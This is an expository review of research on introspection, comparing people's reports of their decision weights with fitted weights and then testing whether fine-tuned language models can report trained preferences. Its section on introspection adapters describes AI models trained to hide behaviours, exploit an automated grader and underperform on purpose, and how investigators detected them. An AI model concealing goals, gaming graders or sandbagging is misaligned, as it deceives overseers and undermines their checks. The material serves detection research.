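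Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that it might help to look at how Alice reaches her decision, and they write two short programs for her. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Reading the program would show which version of Alice was playing, if the quantity labelled as her chance of winning really represented that. If Alice were human, someone would first have to work out what the corresponding states of her brain represent.

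## Choosing homes and films: people's reports tested against observers

A juror gives only one verdict per trial, so her standard is hard to infer from her behaviour. But someone choosing between homes on a screen can make a hundred choices in one sitting, and the experimenter controls every feature of every home. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, used choices like these to check each person's reports individually. Across five studies with 1,144 Americans, they found that people were much better at reporting how much weight they gave each feature than most earlier research had suggested.

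In three of the studies, people whom Morris and colleagues call deciders made 100 choices between two options, each described by nine attributes in a table. Two used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, described by viewers' ratings of qualities such as plot and dialogue. Deciders in that study later had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. Deciders had to wait seven seconds before each choice, so that they would read the table. The instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it afterwards.

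### Six ways to choose between two flats

Most earlier studies of this kind assumed that everyone used the weighted sum from the linear choice rule. Morris and colleagues also allowed for three common shortcuts. A person may consider only one attribute, give equal weight to the attributes she cares about and ignore the others, or notice only which option is higher on each attribute and not by how much. She can use the last shortcut alone or with either of the others, which makes six methods including the full weighted sum.

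The choice of method can change the decision. The woman who cared most about rent had weights of −0.5 for rent, −0.3 for commute and +0.2 for size. Flat A was cheaper, and flat B was closer to work and slightly larger. These are their scores under each method:

| Method | Flat A | Flat B | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | −0.255 | −0.305 | A |
| Weighted sum, higher or lower only | −0.3 | −0.3 | either |
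| Equal weights | −0.55 | −0.35 | B |
| Equal weights, higher or lower only | −1 | 0 | B |
| Rent alone | −0.25 | −0.75 | A |
| Rent alone, higher or lower only | 0 | −1 | A |

Nobody follows a method perfectly, so the model treats each choice as partly random:

P(she takes A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (score of A − score of B)))

The number k measures her consistency. If k is 0, she chooses at random, and if k is large, she nearly always takes the option with the higher score. For each method, Morris and colleagues calculated how probable a person's 100 choices would be, averaged over all the weights and values of k that the method allows. This averaging penalises flexible methods. A weighted sum with suitable weights can reproduce the choices of someone who goes by rent alone, but most of the weights it allows would predict other choices, so that person's choices are more probable under the simpler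 method.

They tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose methods and weights they had set. It identified the right shortcuts for more than 80–90% of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly. The full weighted sum best described only 40% of the real deciders.

Banavar and Bansak (2026), in *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, found a similar mixture when they fitted a model to each person's choices between two immigrants to admit, two Senate candidates or two climate policies. When the two options always differed on every attribute, they classified about 54% of people as deciding by their most important attribute and 30% as using a weighted sum. When the options could tie on an attribute, the figures were 45% and 40%. Most people changed method from one topic to another, so a person may correctly describe how she usually chooses and still be wrong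 about a particular set of choices.

Fitting a method to each person reduces the risk Rakow raised, that a badly chosen model will be mistaken for poor self-knowledge. People also needed a way to describe whichever method they had used, so Morris and colleagues asked deciders for their weights in three ways. Deciders rated each attribute on a 100-point scale, ticked the ones they had cared about, and named the one they had used most. They also said which direction they preferred on each attribute. For each shortcut, they read a description of a person who used it and a person who didn't, then said which person was more like them.

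### How accurate the deciders were

Morris and colleagues correlated each decider's reported weights with their fitted weights across the nine attributes. They also checked whether each decider had identified the whole method, meaning they were right about all three shortcuts.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciders analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
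| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without single-attribute choosers | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Using each person's top three attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Named the fully correct method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row of correlations matters because about half of the people choosing homes went by a single attribute. They scored a perfect 1 if they named it, and naming one attribute is much easier than reporting nine different weights. Only 15% of the people choosing films used a single attribute, which may partly explain their lower average. But in all three studies, leaving these people out lowered the correlations by only about 0.05, so they don't account for most of the accuracy.

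Some of the accuracy could still come from common sense. Everyone knows that a good kitchen makes a home better and heavy traffic makes it worse, so people can easily tell which weights are positive and which are negative. Suppose a woman's true weights are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 for seven good features, and −0.6 and −0.2 for two bad ones. If she has no idea which features matter more to her, and reports 0.5 for every good one and −0.5 for every bad one, her correlation is 0.80, the same as the average in the first homes study. The correlations therefore need a baseline, although this kind of guessing wouldn't work for someone who used a single attribute, since she has to say which one.

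People knew less about their method than about their weights. Most people named the wrong method out of six, though they were right two to three times as often as the 17% expected from guessing. The fitting procedure also makes mistakes, so it would mark some accurate reports as wrong.

One of the shortcuts, ignoring the size of a difference, may be especially hard to report. Someone who decides by rent alone picks the cheaper flat whether she considers how much cheaper it is or only which rent is lower. In the model, the two methods differ only in the pattern of her mistakes, because someone who considers the amounts should make more mistakes when the rents are close. The experimenters made sure that the two homes always differed substantially, so there were few close calls to learn from. She could therefore know that she decided by rent and still be wrong about whether she considered the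 size of the difference.

### Paid observers who saw every choice

Morris and colleagues then recruited observers and paired each one with a decider from the first homes study or the film study. For each of 100 choices, the observer saw the same two options as the decider, waited seven seconds, learned which one the decider had chosen, and clicked on it. The observer then answered the same questions about the decider's weights and method. Only observers earned a bonus for accuracy, so any difference in motivation should have favoured them.

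This control is much stricter than the one in the job-application study, because the observer had the decider's whole record and the comparison used that person's fitted weights.

Deciders still did better than observers. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. The deciders' reports explained about twice as much of the variation in fitted weights as the observers' did for homes, and about five times as much for films. Observers' scores already reflect common sense, such as the knowledge that people dislike traffic, so the gap between the two groups is better evidence of self-knowledge than the deciders' correlation of 0.80 for homes.

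The advantage in naming the method was smaller. Deciders were 24–35% more likely than observers to get it fully right, a difference of roughly ten percentage points. Both differences were statistically significant (p-values of about 0.03), but another measure of how well the reported method fitted the choices showed no clear advantage for deciders choosing films. If deciders had watched themselves choosing, one might expect them to be better at describing both which attributes mattered and how they combined them.

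### What else the deciders could have known

Morris and colleagues say that the deciders plausibly relied on introspection, but they accept that other private knowledge could explain the advantage.

The fitted weights come from the choices alone, so a computer with the observer's record could have reported them almost perfectly. Neither the observers nor the deciders could do that calculation in their heads, so if both groups remembered the choices equally well, the deciders must have had another source of information about their weights. But the deciders may have remembered the choices better. Making a choice probably leaves a stronger memory than watching someone else's and clicking where told, and a bonus may not make up the difference.

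A more serious possibility is that deciders already knew their own tastes. A woman who has lived beside a main road may know before the first choice that she can't stand traffic. If she says afterwards that traffic mattered most, she may be repeating what she already believed, without having noticed anything about her 100 choices.

Morris and colleagues tested one version of this idea and found that demographic similarity had no detectable effect on observers' accuracy. It explained only about 1% of the variation, and the data favoured the hypothesis of no effect by more than five to one on average. The idea predicts an effect because someone from Manhattan, for example, might assume that she will give up space for a good location, as people in Manhattan often do. An observer of similar age and background should share more of these assumptions and so be more accurate.

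This makes it unlikely that deciders relied mainly on beliefs common to people like them. It doesn't rule out beliefs about themselves as individuals, because an observer of the same age, race and sex wouldn't know that the woman used to live beside a main road. Morris and colleagues also found that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and point out that few people have ever chosen a home from a table of ratings. That doesn't rule out individual beliefs either, because the woman could know that she hates noise without having rented many flats.

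All of Morris's deciders gave their reports after choosing. Nisbett and Wilson proposed having stockbrokers state their weights before choosing. If another group in Morris's study had done this, and their stated weights had predicted their later choices just as well, we would not need to suppose that anyone had observed their own choice process.

Such a result would not mean that the deciders were confabulating. If a lasting dislike of traffic causes both the woman's choices and her report, the report is accurate and arguably grounded, and she knows something about herself that the observer doesn't. But she would have no way to notice when her choices stopped following her tastes. If the layout of the table made her give more weight to kitchens, she would still report traffic. Morris and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind, using subtle visual cues that are known to shift people's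 choices. It would resemble the stocking study, except that the experimenters would know how much each cue had shifted each person's choices.

### Telling people to watch themselves

The result is good evidence about people who have been asked to pay attention to how they choose, but it is less general because people renting a flat or picking a film rarely do that. Nisbett and Wilson had allowed that people might report accurately when they pay this kind of attention, and Ericsson and Simon would expect them to.

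We don't know how much the instruction helped, because every decider received it. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing people who are guided to attend to their choice process with people who aren't. They argue that better accuracy in the guided group would be evidence for introspection, since paying attention shouldn't give people a better theory about themselves. I think this is only partly right, because attention could also change how people choose, as thinking aloud did in the gambling task. Someone who knows she is supposed to notice how she decides may settle on a definite rule, such as taking the home with less traffic, and then follow it. Her report would improve because her choices had become easier to describe.

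The length of the task may have a similar effect. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, argue that asking for more than 100 choices tires people and pushes them towards single-attribute rules they wouldn't normally use. Morris and colleagues also worry that repeated, low-stakes choices favour simple methods that people can easily report. They reply that people who used several attributes were also accurate, which is true, but those people may have simplified their choices too. The table also names all nine attributes, whereas in a real flat the light or the smell of the stairwell can affect someone who never thinks of it as an attribute.

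### What decision scientists expected

Before publishing, Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the scientists expected a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights, but the actual correlations were 0.80 and 0.86. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were furthest off, predicting 0.32 on average. The scientists knew that deciders had been told to pay attention to how they chose, so that instruction can't explain the low predictions.

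The scientists predicted that 36% of people would name their method correctly, and 35% and 36% did. So the scientists underestimated how well people know what they weigh, but not how well they know their way of combining it. The forecasts don't address where the deciders' knowledge came from, since the scientists predicted only how accurate the deciders would be.

### Why some people did better than others

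Individual deciders' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues found that the method each person used, how well the model fitted their choices, and how well they understood the questions together explained at most 27% of the variation in accuracy about weights. A questionnaire about self-reflection and insight, a test of attention and a test of reasoning did not predict accuracy after correction for the number of comparisons, so people who considered themselves insightful were not detectably better at reporting how they had chosen.

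Some of the variation is probably noise. A correlation of 0.57 across nine attributes is, by the usual approximation, compatible with a true value from about −0.15 to 0.90, so two equally self-aware people could easily get very different scores. Cash and Oppenheimer found some evidence that the differences are partly real. They tested 239 people twice, a day or two apart, and the gap between a person's stated and fitted weights in the first test correlated at 0.59 with the gap in the second.

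They also tested whether self-knowledge helps people choose. In a study of pop songs, people picked one of three songs from a description and then listened to all three. Those with more accurate reports were not significantly more likely to have picked the song they enjoyed most. Among people who picked the wrong song, those with less accurate reports missed out on more enjoyment, but the correlation was only 0.22, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

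### Weaker results from other tasks

Cash and Oppenheimer's main results look much less impressive than Morris's. Their participants made 14 choices among three homes with six attributes, then divided 100% among the attributes to state how much weight they gave each one. The average correlation between these stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices was about 0.54, and the correlation was similar for jobs, colleges and romantic partners.

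But the two correlations measure different things. Morris and colleagues tested whether each person reported higher weights for the attributes she weighted more. Cash and Oppenheimer tested whether, for each attribute, the people who weighted it more also reported higher weights for it. If everyone cares most about the mortgage and least about lot size, and says so, the first correlation will be high even if nobody knows whether she cares about the mortgage more than her neighbour does. The second correlation would then be close to 0.

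Fourteen choices also leave each person's weights quite uncertain. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly according to their stated weights, and even these scored only 0.59–0.65. Real people scored significantly below that ceiling for homes but not in the other three domains. Weights stated on the first day also predicted new choices on the second day nearly as well as weights fitted on the first day did (81.5% versus 83.6%). Random guessing would get 33% right, though equal weights might do much better.

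In *What You Bring to the Table*, an undergraduate thesis on food choice, Farber (2026) reports that people had almost no insight into how they chose. The 471 participants made 27 choices between foods with nine attributes and ranked the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that their choices identified as most important, when guessing would give 11%. However, Farber couldn't classify 53.8% of the participants as using any systematic strategy. If the choices don't reveal someone's top attribute, a correct report will usually look wrong. 27 choices may also be too few. Morris and colleagues' simulations suggested that they needed about 100 to measure one person's weights, and Cash and Oppenheimer could use 14 only because they drew on the whole sample to help estimate each individual's weights. The thesis is therefore weak evidence that people know less about how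 they choose food than about how they choose homes or films.

Some of Morris's team ran a follow-up that did not use tables of attributes. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* (Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2025), 727 people did tasks designed to produce 11 well-known biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. People's reports of how each bias had affected them correlated with its real effect at 0.3 to 0.45. These correlations are well below those for homes, as one would expect if people find it harder to report influences that nobody has listed for them.

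The new method doesn't account for all the older findings either. Weighted sums fitted the two rheumatologists' judgements closely, so a wrong choice of model probably isn't why those sums differed from how the doctors believed they were judging. The doctors may have misjudged their weights because they had learned to assess patients over years of practice, whereas Morris's deciders had started choosing within the past hour or so.

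No one seems to have independently replicated the observer comparison yet, although Morris and colleagues have made their data and code public. *Worth the Weight* repeated Cash and Oppenheimer's task with 436 more people and also gave it to language models.

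## Language models trained on preferences they were never told

The people who chose homes in the experiment by Morris and colleagues had their tastes long before it began, so it was hard to tell whether they had noticed how they were choosing or already knew that they disliked traffic. Experimenters can't give a person random new preferences, but they can give them to a language model by fine-tuning it on examples that never state those preferences.

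### Models that describe a trained habit

Betley and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Tell me about yourself* to test whether models can report broad tendencies. They fine-tuned models to take risks when choosing between gambles, then asked them in a new context window to describe how they decide between lotteries. In the example Lindsey (2026) gives in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the model answered "Risk-seeking", although no training example had described it that way.

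Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models. When a model was trained on risky gambles, all of its answers about itself matched its new habit. So did 82–85% of the answers from a model trained to write insecure code, and 56–72% from models trained to trick people into saying a secret word. Some questions offered only two answers, such as "secure" or "insecure", so a model could be right by chance. But a model that received only the change produced by gambling training gave the insecure-code answers 18–22% of the time.

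A simple mechanism may be enough to produce these self-descriptions. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning of this kind often amounts to adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts the model's activations the same way for every input, towards a general concept such as risk. Bozoukov and colleagues trained such vectors directly and found that a single vector produced self-descriptions about as accurate as those from fine-tuning.

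Lindsey takes the steering-vector results as a sign that these reports come at least partly from an introspective mechanism. But steering a model towards the concept of risk could make it both choose the risky gamble and answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety, without the model representing anything about itself. One could test this by asking the model how people feel about risk. If it described them as risk-seeking too, its answer about itself would be poor evidence of self-knowledge.

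A model's self-description can also change back after further training. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on data that made them behave harmfully, then on data that reversed the change. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first round than before it or after the second. Their self-ratings therefore changed with their behaviour, though each round of fine-tuning could have changed the two separately.

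Training can make a model less able to describe the preference it learned. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. The share of dishes for which it left out all five rose from 4% to about 90%. Agarwal also asked the model, before and after training, which ingredients a traditional chef would use that it would avoid. It named an average of 0.48 of the five before training, 0.16 after one training method and 0.07 after another.

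The 0.48 can't reflect knowledge of the habit, because the model didn't have it yet. The fall probably happened because the training discouraged the words themselves, and a model that has learned not to write "garlic" can't report that it avoids garlic. The trained model was also much less likely to mention these ingredients when asked what a professional chef would use.

### A hundred characters with random tastes

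A model that calls itself risk-seeking describes only one tendency. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report a whole set of decision weights. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and invented 100 shopping tasks, each for a different character. For example, Macbeth was choosing between flats, and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems.

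The options in each task differed on five attributes. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, and the character always chose the option with the higher weighted sum. They fine-tuned both models on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. Each example contained an instruction to imagine being the character, a description of two options, and the correct answer, "A" or "B".

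The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and fitted weights to those choices. In separate windows, they showed the models more pairs of options and asked how heavily they had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, without saying which option they would take. They averaged ten such reports for each character. The design rules out several easy ways for a model to give the right answer:

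| Feature of the design | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Guessing from what most people like |
| No weights in the training examples | Repeating numbers the model has read |
| A separate window for every choice and report, and no choice in the report | Working out the weights from choices the model can see |
| Weights fitted to the model's new choices | Mistaking a failure to learn the weights for a failure to report them |
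| The same questions put to the untrained models | Success through common sense that survived the training |

The last control is necessary because training didn't instil the weights perfectly. For example, Macbeth's random weights might favour low ceilings while the model keeps some of its original preference for high ones. Its choices would then partly reflect common sense, so a common-sense guess about them would be partly right.

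| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Target weights and the weights the trained model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Trained model's reports and the weights it used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Untrained model's reports and the weights the trained model used | 0.10 | −0.01 |

Both models had therefore learned to choose mostly as the characters would, and their reports contained information that the untrained models didn't have. But the untrained models had never seen the characters' choices, so they aren't a full control for what an outside observer could infer. A person who read Macbeth's 50 choices could also form an idea of what he likes, and a regression could estimate his weights. Plunkett and colleagues didn't compare the models with an outsider who had the same examples, so we don't know whether the models had privileged access.

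These may also not be self-reports, since a model could learn what Macbeth likes the way a reader learns about a character in a novel. But the researchers later got similar results without any characters, using only examples to tell the model how it makes its own choices.

A correlation of 0.54 also doesn't show that the models could report how much each attribute mattered. Suppose a model reports only the direction of each attribute's effect, giving 50 if more of the attribute is better and −50 if more is worse. If the true weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, its reports will correlate with them at 0.87. If it gets the direction right for only four attributes in five, the correlation will still be about 0.52. So the models' reports may have been right about the direction of most attributes' effects but contained little information about their size, although Plunkett and colleagues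 describe the reports as quantitative.

### Teaching the models to report better

Plunkett and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on correct reports of the target weights for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50. They then repeated the experiment with the halves swapped. The correlation between the reports and the weights in use rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The models couldn't have memorised the answers, because the training never included correct reports for the characters in the test.

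The improvement also extended to preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled. They had the models make choices for 100 new characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer, without giving them any examples. Training on reports about the old characters raised the correlation for the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense can guide both choices and reports here, which may explain why the reports were fairly accurate before the training. But the models already had the same common sense then, so it doesn't easily explain the improvement.

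The models might have improved partly because they learned how to use the scale. The prompt called for numbers from −100 to 100 but didn't define what a negative number meant. A model that avoids noisy flats could report 80 for noise, meaning that noise matters a lot, and this would count as badly wrong. Correct examples would teach it to write −80 instead. One could test this by explaining the scale in the prompt and checking whether training still helps as much.

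Plunkett and colleagues point out that 0.75 is close to the 0.80 people achieved in the study of homes. But people could tell from common sense that traffic counts against a home, while the models had to learn from examples whether each random weight was positive or negative. It is also uncertain how far such training generalises. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that the gains from fine-tuning a model on its own behavioural record did not transfer broadly.

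### A preference or a stored statement about it

Fine-tuning can lead a model to report its preferences accurately in two ways. Training on risky gambles might make the model prefer risk, and this preference might cause it to say so. Or the model might separately store a statement like "I am risk-seeking" during training and repeat it when asked. In the second case, the model would still say that it liked risk if the preference disappeared but the stored statement remained.

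Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call the second possibility causal bypassing, meaning that the report is accurate but isn't caused by the state it describes. They quote Betley and colleagues, who had already acknowledged that their results could have come about either way. Plunkett and colleagues likewise accept that training the models to have certain preference weights may also have trained them to report those weights without introspecting.

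Morris and Plunkett expect reports based on stored statements to fail in unfamiliar situations, because training can't supply a correct statement for every situation. A report that depends on the preference itself could remain accurate in those situations.

More experiments that compare reports with choices won't distinguish the two routes, because both predict that reports and choices will match. Researchers have to find out what inside the model produces the reports and what produces the choices. To do this, they need a model whose parameters they can inspect and change.

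### Reports that became accurate late in training

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of all sizes learned to choose well, and the weights they used correlated with the target weights at about 0.9. But only the largest model showed signs of learning to report its new weights accurately.

The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to report the opposite of the preferences they acted on. For example, a model trained to choose small flats might report that it preferred large ones. The researchers have only a tentative explanation for this. Although these reports are inaccurate, an observer who knew they were reversed could still use them to learn something about the model's choices.

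The researchers then trained the largest model again with slightly different settings and tested it along the way:

| Training steps | Weights in use and target weights | Reports and weights in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 steps, the model already chose well, but its reports were poor. Another 2,000 steps improved its choices a little and its reports a great deal, although the training examples contained only choices. So a model can use a standard long before it can report it accurately.

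It is less clear how often this happens. Atkinson and colleagues chose the training settings from 15 random combinations, partly because those settings produced accurate reports after 2,000 steps. When they tried another family of models, Gemma-4, accurate reports again appeared only at the larger of two sizes. This time there was no delay, and the reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor.

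The delay also depended on how the model had to answer. When the researchers let the Qwen3 model write out its reasoning before reporting, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. The model may have tried out imaginary choices in its reasoning and inferred its weights from them, as an outsider could, without any direct access to the weights. The researchers didn't test for this.

### Moving the preferences to earlier layers

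To find what changed between 1,000 and 3,000 steps, Atkinson and colleagues looked at where the model had stored the preferences. They had trained it through an adapter that added a small adjustable part to each of its 64 layers. They removed these parts a few layers at a time and checked when the choices and reports got worse. In the version that reported accurately, they got worse five or six layers earlier than in the other version, so it seemed to store the preferences nearer the start of the computation.

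They suggest that where the preferences enter the computation matters because a model already has machinery for putting information into words. To make a choice, the model only has to answer "A" or "B", which it might settle in its late layers. To report its preference weights, it has to turn them into a list of numbers, and it may be unable to do so if the preferences enter after the layers that would put them into words.

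Layer freezing tests this idea by limiting where the model can store what it learns. The researchers used the Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, which has 40 layers and couldn't report accurately after ordinary training. When they trained adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and left the rest unchanged, the model still learned to choose well, and its reports were much more accurate than when they trained adapters on all 40.

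To test whether the reports improved only because the adapter was smaller, the researchers also froze the early layers and trained the late ones. The correlation between reports and choices was about zero or negative, however many late layers they trained. This is good evidence that where a model stores its preferences affects whether it can report them. It doesn't explain why the preferences moved to earlier layers in the 32-billion-parameter model, where the researchers had frozen nothing.

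### Whether the choice and the report use the same parts

If a model stores its preferences once and uses them both to choose and to report, the same parts of the adapter should matter for both tasks. Atkinson and colleagues measured this overlap, which they call attribution similarity, as follows:

1. They took the 32-billion model as it was after 1,000 steps and after 3,000 steps, and gave each version a small extra adapter trained on the choices of one new character. They kept 32 matched pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later version reported accurately.
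2. They turned each extra adapter up gradually from off to on while the model made choices, and estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to the change in its answers.
3. They did the same while the model reported its weights.
4. They compared the two lists of contributions.

If dᵢ is the contribution of part i to the choice and rᵢ is its contribution to the report, the similarity is

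similarity = Σ dᵢrᵢ / √(Σ dᵢ² × Σ rᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the same parts contribute in the same proportions to both tasks, and 0 if the two lists have no overall relation. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate models, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. Layer 38 contributed most to both tasks in the accurate models. In the inaccurate models, it contributed most to the report, but layer 49 contributed most to the choice.

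The researchers checked these estimated scores by keeping only the parts that scored highest on one task, switching off the rest, and testing the model on the other task. Models that reported accurately needed only an eighth to a twelfth as many parts as inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. Parts that mattered for choosing were therefore also useful for reporting, and vice versa.

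This is evidence that the accurate reports were grounded, and counts against the simplest form of causal bypassing, in which the model stores a preference and a statement about it separately. But all the accurate models were built on the later version and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so the extra 2,000 steps could have increased the overlap for some reason unrelated to accuracy.

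Atkinson and colleagues also made a comparison that avoids this problem. The version at 1,000 steps reported some characters' weights much more accurately than others', so they checked whether the overlap was greater for the characters it reported more accurately. It was only slightly greater, with a correlation of 0.197 (confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375), so overlap accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy.

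Similarity scores also varied widely among the accurate reporters, so a score can't show whether a particular model's report is grounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a correct confabulator, like the man who rightly guesses that rent mattered most to him. A high score may not guarantee accuracy either. If a model used the same stored weights for both tasks but reversed their signs when reporting, its reports would be grounded but wrong.

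A report of this kind can be grounded and accurate even if the model doesn't observe its own decision. The model may store something like a list of Macbeth's weights and use it both to choose and to report. Changing the list would then change both the choices and the reports, so the reports don't come from a separate statement the model has stored about itself. But if the layout of a prompt made the model favour whichever option came first, the list and the report would stay the same, and the report would no longer fully describe how the model chose.

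As with the people choosing homes, experimenters could test for this by adding an influence that changes the model's choices only at the moment of choosing, then checking whether its reports change too. Neither Plunkett's nor Atkinson's experiments included such an influence, so they show at most that models can report a lasting preference.

### Adapters that make models describe themselves

Researchers could also train models directly to give accurate reports, as Plunkett and colleagues did, but on a much wider range of behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, giving each a known behaviour. One copy always chose the cheapest home, another brought up tidal pools in any conversation, and another played down fire risks.

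They then trained one more adapter, the introspection adapter. They attached it to each of these copies in turn and adjusted it until each copy described its own behaviour when asked. A second round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. Researchers can attach the finished adapter to a new model made from the same original to see what that model reports about itself.

The main test was AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests. Their makers had also trained them not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model using various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool. The lead is modest, and ten guesses make success easier, but the adapter wasn't trained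 on these models.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried it on models from other studies:

- Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in code. Five guesses based on the adapter's reports included the right behaviour 58% of the time, though the reports never mentioned the codes.
- One model had learned 52 ways to exploit the flaws of an automated grader. It admitted to 16 with the adapter and 2 without it, but never said that it was trying to please the grader.
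- Two models had learned to underperform on purpose, which ten other detection methods had failed to identify reliably. With the adapter, 33% of their responses claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance.

Models without this behaviour also claimed it in 15.8% of their responses, which makes the 33% less impressive. If one model in 20 underperformed on purpose, a single claim from a model that it does this would raise the probability that it does from 5% to only about 10%.

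Shenoy and colleagues found that models often falsely claim behaviours from the adapter's training, especially when the adapter is attached to the original model. The adapter's report is therefore only a lead, and an investigator needs to know how often other models give the same report.

Singh and colleagues have a different worry, that fine-tuning a model to introspect may install a new mechanism for the task rather than improve an ability the model already has. The adapter would then be more like a tool for reading the model than a way to help it report what it could already detect. Shenoy and colleagues think the information was already accessible, because very small adapters also work. The smallest adapter, a single vector added at one layer, more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions in a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters.

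Shenoy and colleagues also found words related to a trained behaviour in the model's intermediate layers when no adapter was used. For example, a model trained to add safety warnings to every sentence had words about hazards in those layers, but they faded before they could affect its description of itself. Those words might only be part of preparing to write the next warning. They show that the model contained information about the behaviour, which an adapter could learn to put into words whether or not the model could monitor itself. The researchers do not claim that their adapters produce introspection in the strict sense.

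## Language models predicting their own behaviour

Plunkett's and Atkinson's models could report preferences that experimenters had trained into them. Users more often want to know how a model will behave in a situation nobody has tested, such as whether it will drop a correct answer when they object. They can ask the model, and researchers can check its answer by putting the model in that situation many times.

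### Predicting one answer at a time

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict features of their own answers. A typical question was what the second character of the model's answer to a given prompt would be. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model still predicted its own answers better than the second did, and the researchers concluded that it had privileged access to its own behaviour.

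The first model could have done this by simulating the answer. It makes the prediction with the same parameters that would produce the answer, so it can work out how the answer would begin and read off the second character. The second model has different parameters and has to imitate the first from examples. A woman might likewise predict which of two flats she would take by imagining both and noticing which she prefers. Only she can use this method, but she can use it without knowing what standard she decides by, such as how much weight she gives to rent.

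The failures that Binder and colleagues report fit this explanation. Their models often failed when the question concerned a long answer, which a model probably can't simulate before it starts writing. The models had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a user's objection would change their answers. The training also didn't clearly improve their results on other tests of self-knowledge.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, training each on claims about its own behaviour and on claims about the other's. In both cases, the other model predicted the behaviour as well as the model itself did. The earlier positive result may therefore depend on the size of the model or the kind of prediction.

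### Comparing a model with its near-copies

A model may also predict its own behaviour better than another model can because the other model is too different to imitate it well. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) therefore used no fine-tuning and compared 21 open models, including near-copies such as versions of one model trained from different random starting points.

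They measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways, using pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical. The direct measure was how much more probable the model found one sentence than the other:

log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured the answer "1" over "2". If a model uses its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match those probabilities more closely than they match another model's.

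The models' answers and the probabilities they assigned both usually favoured the right sentence. But on the 294 pairs hard enough to separate the models, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's answers fitted its near-copies' probabilities about as well as its own, and fitted those of unrelated models only about 0.03 worse. When Song and colleagues corrected for how similar the models were, they found no extra advantage for a model predicting itself. A second experiment, on which word comes next in a text, gave the same result.

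The correction could hide real introspection, though. Suppose model A does read its own probabilities, with some random error. Its answers will then correlate with model B's probabilities at

r(A's answers, B's probabilities) = r(A's answers, A's probabilities) × r(A's probabilities, B's probabilities)

Similarity would account for all of A's advantage, so the correction would remove it. The data still favour Song's conclusion, because the answers fitted unrelated models slightly better than similarity alone would imply. This would be expected if the answers came from knowledge of English that all the models share.

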